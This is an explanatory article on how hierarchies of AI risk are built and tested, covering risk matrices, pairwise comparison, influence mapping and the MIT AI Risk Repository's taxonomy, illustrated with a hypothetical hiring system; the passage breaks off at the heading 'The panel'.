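# How hierarchies of AI risk are built, used and tested

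## Risk, risk factors and the kinds of hierarchy

A hierarchy of AI risk ranks kinds of harm, individual AI systems or AI models by seriousness, so that those at the top get more attention, stricter rules or earlier action. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into levels and bans those in the top level. AI developers set levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and researchers have asked experts which risks matter most. Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and disaster planning, and people don't always use it the same way.

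### What a risk is

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act uses nearly the same wording, as Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati point out in *AI-Related Risk* (2024). General management standards use the word more broadly. The international vocabulary of risk terms, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good. A note in ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2023), the main international guidance on managing AI risk, warns that the two senses often cause confusion. Ranking harms requires the safety sense, so "risk" has that sense from here on.

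A hypothetical company uses an AI system to read job applications and reject the weak ones, but the system sometimes rejects people who could do the job well. Zanotti and colleagues split such a risk into three components, using a method from disaster research.

The hazard is the property, condition or event that can cause harm, here the system's tendency to score some qualified people too low. Exposure means the people, assets or institutions that the hazard can reach, here everyone whose application goes through the system. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt those people. An applicant whose savings are running out, in a town where every large employer bought the same software, may lose far more than one with three other offers. The international vocabulary defines exposure slightly differently, as the extent to which someone is subject to an event.

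Risk requires all three components. A biased hiring system on a test server that reads no real applications carries a hazard but no risk. Zanotti and colleagues note that risk can be high even when the hazard is minimal, if exposure is high. For example, if the system wrongly rejects 1 in 100 qualified applicants, it would reject two people a year at a firm with 200 qualified applicants, while the same software would reject 20,000 on a job platform with two million.

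The split is useful mainly because each component has its own remedies. The company can reduce the hazard by retraining or withdrawing the system, the exposure by using it for only a few kinds of post, and the vulnerability by giving rejected applicants a quick appeal to a human recruiter. Zanotti and colleagues still define risk by likelihood and severity, and use the split to analyse it further.

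### Risk factors and how people find them

A risk factor is a condition that makes a harm more likely or more severe without being the harm itself. If the company rushes its system into use because a rival already has one, it is less likely to test the system on older applicants first. The rush is the risk factor, and any unfair rejections that result are the harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that the same kind of competitive pressure, when it leads AI developers to cut corners on safety, may be a particularly important source of catastrophic risk. The paper loosely defines this as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths.

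The international vocabulary has no entry for "risk factor". Its nearest terms are "risk source", an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination, and "risk driver", a factor with a major influence on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well the standard methods work for the most capable general-purpose systems. It treats hazards as the class of risk sources that have inherently harmful properties. Other sources, such as poor data or unclear authority over decisions, cause harm through the way an organisation or a system works, and "risk factor" mostly refers to these. The line between hazards and risk factors depends on which harm the analysis starts from because, as Koessler and Schuett observe, a risk source can have sources of its own.

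The quickest way to find risk factors is to start from an existing list. Steimers and Schneider built one at a German institute for occupational safety and published it in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022). They drew candidate sources from the research literature, then compared them with published quality-assurance measures, work on certifying AI applications, and drafts from the international standards subcommittee on AI. Finally, they applied the list to recent fatal accidents, reasoning that a risk assessment using it should have addressed the technical faults that investigators later found. This test showed that the list was missing weak hardware, so they added it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the result as eight sources, three ethical and five concerning reliability and robustness.

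Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 has seven, which the US standards body ANSI, in *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists. Five match:

| Steimers and Schneider | ISO/IEC 23894, Annex B |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the task and usage environment | Complexity of environment |
| Transparency and explainability | Lack of transparency and explainability |
| Degree of automation and control | Level of automation |
| System hardware | System hardware issues |
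| Technological maturity | Technology readiness |
| Fairness, privacy, security | No separate entry (all three appear among the standard's objectives) |
| No separate entry | Risk sources related to machine learning; system life cycle issues |

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, since Steimers and Schneider checked their list against work by the subcommittee that wrote the standard. The accident test is better evidence because the list could have failed it, and in one respect did. But the test covers only deaths that led to a technical investigation. There is usually no such investigation when software wrongly rejects a job applicant, so the test provides little evidence of whether the list would catch failures in hiring.

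The fairness entry is still a good start for the hiring system. Steimers and Schneider write that unfair decisions can come from a biased objective, unbalanced data, human prejudice in the training data or in later feedback, and the choice of where to use the system. If past recruiters favoured graduates of a few universities, a model trained on their decisions may do so too.

For general-purpose models, a list of risk sources needs additional entries. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for such models counts among risk sources what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings let it do, for instance through tools or access. They find that many developers' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and cover how and where people use the model less systematically.

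A second approach is guided brainstorming. In a hazard identification study (HAZID), a group meets early in a project to name hazards, the events that might trigger them, their likely consequences and the controls already in place. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the group goes through the design piece by piece and applies set guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each piece. For the hiring system, "no" might lead the group to ask what happens when no human sees a rejection, and "more" might lead it to ask what happens when applications triple in a week. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) combines looser guidewords with "what if" questions, such as "What if an applicant spent six years caring for a parent and has no job titles for those years?"

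A group can also start with the harm and work backward. In the fishbone method, the group writes the harm at the head of a diagram, draws broad categories of cause as the bones (such as people, equipment, methods and management), and asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. Suppose a hiring system rejects a qualified nurse. It rejected her because her score was low, and her score was low because the model marks down gaps in employment. The model does this because it was trained on the decisions of past recruiters, who did the same. Nobody noticed because the company tested only overall accuracy. That last cause belongs on the management bone, and a group looking only at the software would have missed it.

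Koessler and Schuett recommend the method because it is simple and quick, but its results depend on the choice of categories, and it follows straight chains of cause and effect. They consider it unsuitable for feedback loops such as competitive dynamics, which they count among the most important risk factors. Scenario analysis, which works forward from causes to outcomes, suits that case better. A group picks a few driving forces, such as the number of competing developers and the strictness of regulation, combines them into possible futures and asks what risks each would bring. There is little evidence that these futures come about, so Koessler and Schuett advise against using them as predictions.

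Incident databases can support any of these methods. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports and may overrepresent events that drew publicity.

### The steps of an assessment

Finding risk factors is an early part of a longer procedure. The general standard, ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018), lists the steps in order as criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. Ziosi and colleagues call the last step mitigation because only measures that reduce harm count for safety purposes.

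Risk criteria are set before the assessment so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the result. Older industries use numerical criteria. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, used as a proxy for risk, that trigger set safeguards.

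The hiring company might decide that its system may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. During identification, it finds the employment-gap problem from the fishbone diagram. For the analysis, it runs the system on 1,000 past applicants whom a separate panel judged qualified, and the system rejects 50 of them, or 5%. With 20,000 qualified applicants a year, that rate would mean 1,000 wrong rejections. If interviews suggest that one in ten of those people would face long unemployment, about 100 would suffer the more severe outcome. During evaluation, the company compares the 5% rate with its 2% limit and finds that the system fails.

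The usual order of preference for mitigation, which Steimers and Schneider take from a guide for writers of safety standards, is to make the design itself safe, failing that to add safeguards, and failing that to inform users. Suppose the company can't easily rebuild the model, so it has recruiters read every rejection close to the cut-off. Repeating the test then gives 15 wrong rejections in 1,000. This 1.5%, about 300 people a year, is the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards), and it meets the criterion.

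Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If the recruiters wrongly rejected 3% of qualified applicants before the software arrived, the safeguarded system lowers the rate by 1.5 percentage points. Compared with a rival product that wrongly rejects 1%, it adds half a point. Both figures are correct, so a company can make its system look better by choosing which one to publish. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models as baselines. A baseline that moves with the industry can hide a rise in absolute risk.

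In the international vocabulary, "risk assessment" covers identification, analysis and evaluation, but Steimers and Schneider treat evaluation as a separate step after risk assessment.

### Taxonomies, rankings and tiers

People use "hierarchy" for three different products of this work. One is a taxonomy, a sorted list of kinds of risk, often nested, with narrow kinds inside broad ones. Koessler and Schuett give an example from aviation, where a scheme for the causes of human mistakes divides unsafe actions into errors and violations, and divides errors into those of decision, skill and perception. *The AI risk repository* contains a nested taxonomy of AI risks. A higher category in such a taxonomy is more general, but not necessarily a higher priority for funding. Steimers and Schneider list fairness first, but they don't claim that it outweighs hardware failure.

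A ranking orders risks from most to least serious by a stated criterion. It may show that one risk ranks above another without showing whether either calls for action.

Tiers are a few ordered levels, each with its own duties or safeguards. The AI Act is the best-known example. Zanotti and colleagues describe its four levels: prohibited systems, such as those for social scoring; high-risk systems, which must meet strict requirements; systems such as chatbots, whose makers owe users some transparency; and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters. Tiers leave the systems within each level unordered, so a ranking can be converted into tiers but can't be recovered from them.

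### Four questions, and why the criterion decides the order

Because the schemes differ this much, it helps to ask the same four questions about each: what it ranks, by what criterion, on what evidence, and what follows for the items it ranks highest.

Suppose the hiring company uses its complaints log to rank its five AI tools by the number of complaints each drew last year, then audits the tool with the most. The log is weak evidence because applicants who never learn that software rejected them don't complain about the software, so the hiring system may well rank last.

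The criterion can reverse an order even when everyone accepts the evidence. Take two risks on a severity scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (worst), with these chances for each level if the harm occurs:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 3.2 |

The mean severity of A is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, and that of B is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2, so A ranks first by mean severity. B ranks first by the chance of the worst outcome, which is 20% for B and zero for A. If level 4 also counts as bad enough, A ranks first again, because it reaches level 4 or higher 50% of the time and B only 40%.

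The mean also depends on how bad each level is taken to be. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so that the five count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the mean is 550 for A and about 2,232 for B, so B leads by the mean as well. Even if the first four levels stay at 1 to 4, B overtakes A once level 5 counts for more than 6.5. Averaging the plain level numbers therefore assumes that level 5 is a quarter worse than level 4.

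## Three methods for computing an order of risks

Once people have judged the risks on a list, they need a rule that turns those judgments into an order. In a risk matrix, the rule is a coloured table of likelihood and severity. In pairwise comparison, people judge two risks at a time, and a calculation converts their judgments into weights. Influence mapping orders factors by cause and effect, so a factor's place on the list reflects its causal role rather than how serious it is.

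### Risk matrices

A risk matrix has likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each usually divided into three to five bands. Every cell has a colour, commonly red for the highest priority, yellow for the middle and green for the lowest. Someone rates each risk on both scales, finds the cell where the ratings meet and reads off the colour. Koessler and Schuett add that the likelihood scale needs a time horizon, such as the next year. They also note that a company can attach rules to the cells, such as that it must always treat a risk rated highest on both scales.

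A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one when ratings fall near the border between two bands. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale into two bands at 0.5. An AI company rates the risk that its chatbot leaks customers' messages at 0.51 on both scales, which puts it in the red cell. Its expected loss, likelihood times severity, is 0.26. The company rates the risk that someone uses the chatbot to shut down a hospital's network at 0.49 for likelihood and 1.0 for severity. This risk lands in a yellow cell, although its expected loss of 0.49 is nearly twice as large.

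*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined the mathematics behind such errors and proposed conditions that a sensible matrix should meet. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post for project managers, presents the proofs.

Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge, because lines of equal expected loss slope downward across any such edge, and some risks on the green side would have a higher expected loss than some on the red side. Red cells also can't sit in the bottom row or the leftmost column, because those cells include risks whose likelihood or severity is almost zero.

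Betweenness requires that a small rise in likelihood and severity never moves a risk directly from green to red. The two-by-two matrix fails this condition because a move from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.51) turns a green risk red while the expected loss rises from 0.24 to 0.26. Consistent colouring requires risks with the same expected loss to have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this because lines of equal loss are curved and cell borders are straight, so Cox applied the condition only to the red and green cells.

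For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the conditions leave exactly one colouring:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

With cuts at one-third and two-thirds, no green risk has an expected loss above 0.33 and no red risk has one below 0.44, so red risks are correctly ranked above green ones. Yellow risks can still be ranked wrongly. A risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.67 is red with an expected loss of 0.45, while one with likelihood 0.66 and severity 1.0 is yellow with an expected loss of 0.66. A 33% chance of the worst harm on the scale is green, but a risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.34 is yellow, even though its expected loss is about a third as large. These errors matter for catastrophic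 AI risks because the case for acting on them often rests on a fairly small chance of extreme harm.

For such risks, Koessler and Schuett suggest adding "global" as a severity band above "catastrophic" and giving severity more weight than likelihood. In their example, a global risk in the third-highest likelihood band may get top priority, while a risk in the third-highest severity band and the highest likelihood band gets second priority. If both scales have five equal bands, those two cells cover the same range of expected loss, from 0.32 to 0.60, and Cox's colouring rule would give them the same colour. Ranking them differently makes sense if severity rises more steeply than the band numbers, and a company that does so should state how steeply.

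Matrices rank risks least accurately when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, which is roughly the pattern with chatbots. If likelihood in the two-by-two matrix always equals 0.75 minus severity, a risk with severity 0.1 has likelihood 0.65 and falls in a yellow cell, with an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with severity 0.3 has likelihood 0.45 and falls in the green cell, with an expected loss of 0.135. Under this assumption, the matrix ranks every yellow risk above every green one even though the yellow risks all have lower expected losses, so ordering them at random would be more accurate.

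Cox's argument was theoretical, so Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested it on Canadian data for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections did tend to be rarer (rank correlation −0.81). Expected losses in the green cells ranged from 0.003 to 3, so the matrix gave the same rating to infections whose expected losses differed a thousandfold. But no yellow infection had a lower expected loss than a green one. Almost all the infections were green, so such a reversal had little chance to appear. Vatanpour and colleagues produced reversals only by generating hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

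The top band of a scale often has no upper limit, which causes a different error. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from Cox in which one tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound spill gets higher priority because it is rated more severe, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Rating risks from AI systems with millions of users can lead to the same mistake, since a minor error that occurs ten thousand times a day may share a frequency band with one that occurs weekly.

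Even so, matrices remain among the most common tools for evaluating risk, and Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend them to AI companies. A group can fill one in without much data or any software, rate a data leak and a damaged reputation on the same chart, and show the result to directors or auditors. If the ratings are accurate and the matrix meets Cox's conditions, the red cells are a reasonable place to start a fuller analysis. The green cells are a less reliable guide to what a company can ignore, because they can include the rare, extreme harms in the bottom row.

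Some evidence counts against the argument that anyone can read a matrix. The Winton Centre at Cambridge University, which studied how the public understands matrices, asked people which of two risks was worse according to the numbers. Participants got 7 of 18 comparisons right, fewer than the 9 expected from guessing.

Even a reader who understands the table perfectly can't use it to rank two risks in the same cell. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example under 10%. The matrix also can't show that ten green risks may together cause more harm than one yellow risk. Koessler and Schuett point out that ratings also depend on how finely risks are divided. If a company splits "misuse of our model for fraud" into twelve kinds of fraud, each gets a lower rating than the whole, so one red risk can become a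 dozen green ones even though nothing in the world has changed.

### Observable indicators for the ratings

The calculations so far take the ratings as given, but Cox also notes that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. Murphy and Matthews (2026) address this problem in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They argue that teams tend to rate their own projects as safe, partly out of optimism and partly because a high risk rating can delay a launch. Their framework replaces the direct question of how likely or how bad a harm is with 64 factors that an organisation can document and an auditor can check.

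The factors fall into seven categories of risk, each with separate lists for impact and likelihood. For data risks, the impact factors include how sensitive the data is and how much of it the system holds, and the likelihood factors include the quality of the sources and the complexity of handling. The hiring company from the previous section would replace its guess at the likelihood of biased decisions with a record of whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether this use of AI is new, how diverse the applicants are and how often bias incidents have happened before.

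Murphy and Matthews offer a rule of thumb for turning factors into ratings. Each rating starts at 1 (very low) and rises by one step, up to 5, for every factor that applies. In their example, a system that might expose sensitive data has many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data, so its impact is at least 1 + 3 = 4. The overall score is then

likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5),

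with each of the three ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. If two likelihood factors apply and the company rates its controls at 3, the score is 3 × 4 × (1 − 3/5) = 4.8.

This is an improvement because a company can show which factors it counted, and on what evidence, when someone disputes a rating of 4. After an incident, it can also check whether it missed a factor. But the scores are not very reliable. "Very sensitive" and "very valuable" describe much the same data, and an assessor who counts them as one factor gets an impact of 3 and a score of 3.6. Murphy and Matthews accept that some factors overlap and expect small overlaps to have minimal effect on additive scores, but on a five-point scale a single duplicate changes the rating by a whole point. Four factors are enough to reach the maximum, so a system with nine gets the same rating as a system with four. A company can also reduce any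 score to zero by rating its own controls 5.

The formula also multiplies ratings that only indicate an order. Krisper objects to this practice in general, since a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much of anything as a rating of 2. Murphy and Matthews present the rule as a flexible starting point for expert judgment and say the framework still needs testing in real organisations. There is no evidence so far that it leads to fewer incidents or better decisions.

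### Pairwise comparison

Counting one step per factor gives every factor the same weight, but people rarely believe that all factors matter equally. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives unequal weights by comparing items in pairs. For each pair, a person decides which item matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more).

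Suppose a manager at the chatbot company compares an attack on a hospital network (A), a leak of private messages (B) and wrong advice about refunds (C). She judges A three times as serious as B and five times as serious as C, and B twice as serious as C. The opposite comparisons are the reciprocals, so B is a third as serious as A. A simple way to get the weights is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root (because there are three items) and divide by the sum of the cube roots, which is 3.80:

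| | A | B | C | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Saaty's own calculation uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix. The row method gives the same weights for three items and approximates them for more.

The manager's answers are slightly inconsistent. If A is three times as serious as B, and B twice as serious as C, then A should be six times as serious as C, but she said five. The consistency ratio measures how far such answers conflict. Its first step is to multiply each weight by its column total and add the results, which gives 3.0037. Perfectly consistent answers about three items would give 3. Dividing the excess by n − 1, here 2, gives the consistency index, 0.0018. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for three-item tables filled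 in at random, gives a ratio of about 0.003.

The usual limit is 0.1, so her answers pass easily. If she had called C five times as serious as A, her judgments would be circular and the ratio would be about 1.2, worse than random answers. Studies treat failures differently. *Malaria Risk Map Using Spatial Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis along Yunnan Border* required experts to revise their comparisons until the ratio fell below 0.1. *Risk mapping of peste des petits ruminants virus spread in nine countries*, a study of a livestock disease, set the limit at 0.14 and excluded all the answers of any expert who reached it. A low ratio does not make an expert right, because someone who is wrong about every risk still scores zero if their answers are perfectly consistent.

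*Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) describes the full form of the method, which has the three levels that give it its name: a goal at the top, criteria in the middle and alternatives at the bottom. People first compare the criteria with each other, then the alternatives under each criterion. An alternative's final score is the sum of its weights under the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight.

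Since the 1980s, critics have objected that this last step allows rank reversal, in which adding an item to the list changes the order of the items already on it. Suppose likelihood and severity count equally, and voice-cloning fraud is three times as likely as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital but a quarter as severe. The fraud's weights are 0.75 for likelihood and 0.20 for severity, an average of 0.475. The hospital attack's weights are 0.25 and 0.80, an average of 0.525, so it ranks first.

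Now someone adds an attack on a water company, as likely and as severe as the hospital attack. The weights under each criterion must still add up to 1, so adding this attack lowers the weights of the other two risks. The fraud gets 0.60 for likelihood and 0.11 for severity, an average of 0.356, and each attack gets 0.20 and 0.44, an average of 0.322. The fraud now ranks first, although the judgments about the fraud and the hospital attack have not changed.

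Saaty replied that such reversals can be legitimate, because the worth of an option sometimes depends on what else is available. A buyer may lose interest in a rare object after seeing a second copy. For cases where the other options should not matter, he offered an "ideal" version of the method, which divides each weight by the largest weight under the same criterion instead of making the weights add up to 1. The fraud then scores 0.625 and the hospital attack 0.667, whether or not the water company is included.

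The reply about rare objects doesn't carry over well to harms, since an attack on a water company doesn't make an attack on a hospital any less severe. The ideal version helps only if the new item doesn't set a new maximum. Suppose the new item is a catastrophe ten times as severe as the hospital attack and equally likely. The catastrophe ranks first with about 0.67. The hospital attack's severity score drops from 1 to 0.1, so its average falls to about 0.22 and the fraud overtakes it with 0.51. Lists that mix everyday harms with extreme ones, as many lists of AI risks do, are therefore especially prone to such reversals. Multiplying likelihood by severity would avoid them, because the fraud would score 3 × 1 and the hospital attack 1 × 4 whatever else was on the list.

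In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) had security experts use the process to rank attributes of attacks on machine-learning systems, such as what the attacker needs, the effect of the attack and how well it works. Some attacks require access to the training data and the model itself, while others require only the ability to send the model queries and read its answers. The researchers derived a severity score for each attack from the experts' rankings. The scores then go into an attack graph, which maps the routes an intruder could take through a company's systems.

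The experts judged attributes instead of whole attacks, so a newly discovered attack can in principle get a score without changing the others, which avoids rank reversal. The scores order attacks by severity but don't show how often each attack happens, so by themselves they don't rank risk.

The method also becomes laborious with long lists, since n items need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covers 24 kinds of risk. Comparing every pair once would have taken 276 judgments from each expert, even with a single criterion. More fundamentally, the weights are only relative. The manager's 0.65 for the hospital attack would be the same whether all three risks were trivial or disastrous, so she can't tell from it whether any of them needs action.

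### Influence mapping

Pairwise comparison treats the items on a list as separate, but risk factors cause one another. Interpretive structural modelling, which the systems scientist John Warfield introduced in 1973, orders factors by cause. The factors might be, for example, competitive pressure, shortened testing, unsafe release and harm. For every pair, experts decide whether either influences the other. *Analysis of Internet of Things Implementation Barriers in the Cold Supply Chain* (2024) gives the usual code: V if the first factor influences the second, A if the second influences the first, X if the influence goes both ways and O if there is none.

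Here the experts find three direct links. Competitive pressure leads to shortened testing, shortened testing leads to unsafe release, and unsafe release leads to harm. The analyst enters each link as a 1 in a table, and also enters a 1 for each factor's link to itself. Multiplying the table by itself, with every positive result written as 1, adds the two-step links, such as the one from competitive pressure to unsafe release. Another multiplication adds the three-step link from competitive pressure to harm. After that nothing changes, and the result is the reachability matrix:

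| From \ To | Pressure | Testing | Release | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortened testing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe release | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The levels come from a rule of Warfield's. For each factor, the analyst lists every factor it reaches and every factor that reaches it. A factor goes to the top level if all the factors it reaches also reach it. Harm reaches only itself, so it goes to the top level. The analyst then removes harm and repeats the search. Unsafe release now reaches only itself, so it goes to the second level. Repeating the process puts shortened testing on the third level and competitive pressure at the bottom. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) applies this rule to eight groups of reasons for building AI ethically.

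A factor's position shows only where it stands in the causal chain, with the deepest driver at the bottom and the harm at the top. Harm would be at the top whether it meant a wrong refund or a thousand deaths, so the order doesn't rank factors by seriousness, though it is easy to misread that way. The deepest driver also isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. A regulator may find it much easier to require a minimum testing period than to reduce competition between AI companies.

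Feedback can erase the order among some factors. Suppose the experts add that one company's early release increases the pressure on its rivals. Competitive pressure, shortened testing and unsafe release now each lead to the others. Harm still goes at the top, but the other three share one level below it. *Iterative Hierarchy and Ranking Process (IHRP)* (2023) reports that existing versions of the method struggle to build a proper hierarchy for densely connected systems. This happens because the more links experts report, the more factors end up in loops, as in the example. Koessler and Schuett's worry that the fishbone method can't handle competitive dynamics applies here in a milder form, because the analyst can see that a loop exists but can't order the factors inside it.

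Published applications to AI mostly deal with barriers to adoption. Bashar et al. (2026) mapped what keeps customers from accepting AI in customer service, using a variant of the method that also records how each link works. They found that lack of trust and concerns about data privacy were the fundamental problems, and that loss of social interaction was an outcome near the top of the hierarchy. They conclude that promoting the service as useful and easy to use will not work until managers deal with trust and privacy.

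Standard structural modelling records only whether one factor influences another, so weak and strong influences count equally. It also doesn't record whether a factor increases or decreases the one it influences. A publicised accident might lead companies to test for longer, for example, but the table would mark that link with a 1, the same as a link that shortens testing. In a related method called DEMATEL (decision-making trial and evaluation laboratory), experts rate how strongly each factor influences every other one. A matrix calculation then separates the factors that mostly influence others from those that mostly respond.

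*Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* (Venugopal, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combined DEMATEL with the analytic hierarchy process. The 15 experts were five healthcare practitioners, six AI researchers and data scientists, and four specialists in policy and regulation, each with at least ten years of experience. Over two rounds, they refined a list of 15 challenges to using AI to predict patients' risks, then compared the challenges and rated how much each influenced the others. The most influential drivers included data privacy, data quality, the lack of AI governance and the ability of different systems to exchange data. Human and ethical concerns mostly appeared as effects of other challenges.

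The panel was small, and its ratings record what experienced people believe about causes. The study did not test whether fixing data quality eases the concerns above it. The list also consists of obstacles to adoption, which overlap only partly with risk factors. Poor data is both, because it delays a hospital's AI project and makes the system's predictions worse. Doctors' distrust of the system is also an obstacle, but it may protect the patient when a prediction is wrong.

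## The MIT risk repository and the ranking by 272 experts

Every method described so far starts from an existing list of risks. There are dozens of such lists for AI, and they only partly overlap. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland merged them into one database, the AI Risk Repository, and then asked 272 experts to rate its 24 kinds of risk. Earlier surveys mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, so this survey is one of the few that compare AI risks with each other.

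### Merging 74 lists

Peter Slattery and colleagues, who describe the database in *The AI risk repository*, started from the problem that different lists of AI risks used the same words to mean different things. For example, "privacy" referred to a model leaking its training data in one list and to freedom from government surveillance in another. In April 2024 they searched for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They had 17,288 records after adding those from reference lists and experts' suggestions.

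Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread, partly because the last 50 had contained nothing relevant. They nearly missed one paper they already knew was important, which a bug had left several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a second model, it came up within the first two records. The screening produced 43 qualifying documents, and recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31. The team excluded lists about a single sector or a single kind of risk, and anything not in English, so a framework published only in Chinese isn't included.

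The repository records every category and subcategory from the 74 documents in its original wording, for a total of 1,725 entries. An entry can be a broad heading or a narrow item, and many of the documents list the same danger, so the total is closer to a count of mentions than of separate dangers.

To sort the entries, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing taxonomy, tried to place the entries in it, changed the taxonomy wherever entries didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. Their starting point was a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The entries that didn't fit were mostly about failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

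| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
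| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones); dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%). The rest were too vague or didn't describe a risk. On average, a source document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 20. Risks from many AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the documents and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. Because the repository contains no likelihoods or severities, these shares show only what people who write lists have thought about so far, not how serious the risks are.

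One reviewer assigned each entry to a category and discussed the hard ones with the team. Some entries fit more than one category. AI-written propaganda, for instance, fits under both misinformation and misuse. The reviewer chose the most relevant category for these entries, but others could disagree with the choice, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

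### Sorting the same risks by cause

The domains sort risks by the kind of harm. A second taxonomy sorts the same entries by how the harm comes about, and the team built it the same way, starting from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy. For each entry, the reviewer recorded three things:

| | Options, with share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI system 42%; human 38%; both or unclear 21% |
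| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35%; the rest unclear |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | After deployment 62%; before deployment 13%; both or unclear 25% |

Suppose a manager tells the developers of the hiring system from the first section to make it mark down women in their early thirties. The cause is human, intentional and before deployment. If the system instead learned from old decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, and rejects the nurse for that reason, a reviewer would probably record the cause as AI, unintentional and after deployment. Both cases are discrimination, so they fall in the same category of the domain taxonomy. But better testing would help much more with the second, because in the first the company already knows what its system does.

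The nurse's case also shows the weak point of classifying risks by cause. The software rejected her, but people chose the training data and decided to test only overall accuracy. The reviewers followed the wording of the original lists, so whether a cause counts as "AI" or "human" depends largely on that wording. Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks arise from people and AI systems together and that this is rarely explicit in existing lists. They could classify 1,480 entries (86%) by cause. The nearly even split between AI and humans therefore reflects how people write about risk, and a regulator shouldn't use it to decide where accidents begin.

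### The panel

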